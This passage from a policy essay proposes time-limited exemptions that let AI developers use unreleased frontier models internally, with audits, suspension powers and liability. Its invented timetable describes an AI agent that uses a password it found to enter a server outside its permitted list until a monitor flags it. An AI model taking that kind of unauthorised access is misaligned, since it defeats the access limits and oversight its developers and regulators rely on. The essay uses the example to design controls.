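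Someone also needs the power to order a stop, and a high threshold would make that power hard to use. The October headline of *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, in Tom's Hardware, described a draft that would apply only if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. In the days before the Hugging Face break-in, officials would probably have struggled to show that OpenAI's tests met that standard. For an exempt model, a breach of the filed limits should be enough to justify a temporary suspension, because the developer agreed to those limits in exchange for the exemption.

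### What ends the exemption

A waiting period delays internal use but doesn't limit how long it lasts. Under either Amodei's rule or annawang's, a company could use a model like Anthropic's Model 2 in-house indefinitely once the wait was over. Brinton would tie a model's use in AI research to its public release, which could lead companies to release models too early.

A fixed term would avoid both problems. The exemption could last 180 days from the first filing and end sooner if the company released the model or seriously broke the conditions. This is shorter than the 12 months Utah gives its pilots because a frontier model may have a successor well before then. A single term should cover the whole model family, since otherwise a company could restart it every week by filing a newly adjusted version. When the term ended, the company would have to complete the postponed tests and report,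 obtain a renewal with new evidence, or stop using the model. It would still have to protect the weights until it deleted them.

The exemption should not protect a company from lawsuits at any point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability. If the exemption did shield them, a company could meet every condition, carelessly harm an outsider and leave the victim to pay.

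### An illustrative frontier model

The developer, model and events in the following timetable are invented to illustrate the 30-day, 60-day and 180-day limits suggested above.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March | The developer files the model's fingerprint, its safety case and a list of permitted users, tools and computers. The wait and the 180-day term begin |
| 1–30 March | Staff and outside testers run the model on isolated computers, including a version without safeguards |
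| 31 March | The auditor confirms that the tests took place. Forty named engineers start using the model on copies of the company's code, without internet access |
| 12 April | The developer files a fine-tuned version. Engineers keep using the old one until 12 May |
| 30 April | After 60 days, the model may help with AI research |
| 18 May | An agent finds a password in a file and uses it to enter a company server outside its permitted list. A monitor raises an alert, and an engineer stops the agent within 30 minutes |
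| 19 May | The developer reports the breach. The regulator suspends all use outside the isolated computers |
| 2 June | The developer files an updated safety case, having removed stored passwords and blocked the route to the server |
| 16 June | The auditor confirms that the repairs work. The regulator lets the engineers resume coding but keeps the ban on AI research |
| 28 August | The exemption expires. The developer has a newer model and does not seek a renewal, so staff stop using this one |

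The engineers would have the model for 121 of the 180 days, and it would help with AI research for only 18. Most of this loss comes from the incident, because the suspension does not extend the term. A company that expected such a loss would have good reason to remove stored passwords before its first filing.

California's law probably would not require a report on the May breach, since nobody was hurt and the agent deceived no one. The response also depends on the monitor. If it had failed to flag the login, or if staff had dismissed the alert as OpenAI's did in June 2026, engineers would have kept using the model until August and the regulator would not have learned of the breach.

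### A small university model under the same rules

Suppose a university group also starts work on 1 March, on a language model that summarises medical papers. The model has 3 billion weights, and the group trains it on 60 billion pieces of text. Training takes about 10^21 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of multiplying those two numbers together and then by six. That is roughly 1/90,000 of the Californian threshold.

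The group would only have to keep a short record of what it had trained, who could use the model and what the model could reach, much as a European laboratory keeps its risk assessments for the safest class of biological work. It would not have to register, file a fingerprint or receive an auditor, and nothing would expire on 28 August. Its students could use the model that afternoon.

Conditions would apply again if, for example, the students removed the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model to study how it helps with hacking. That model would be far more capable than their own, even though they had done little training themselves. Requiring a full filing would make little sense, because anyone can download the same weights. But the students should notify a university committee, keep the altered model on an isolated computer and report any escape. A company doing the same experiment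 would face the same conditions, whereas New York's law exempts universities as such.

If the group instead wanted to study a company's unreleased frontier model, the company could add the researchers to its list of permitted users. They would then work under the company's limits without filing anything themselves. They would still need the company's consent, which the exemption cannot provide.
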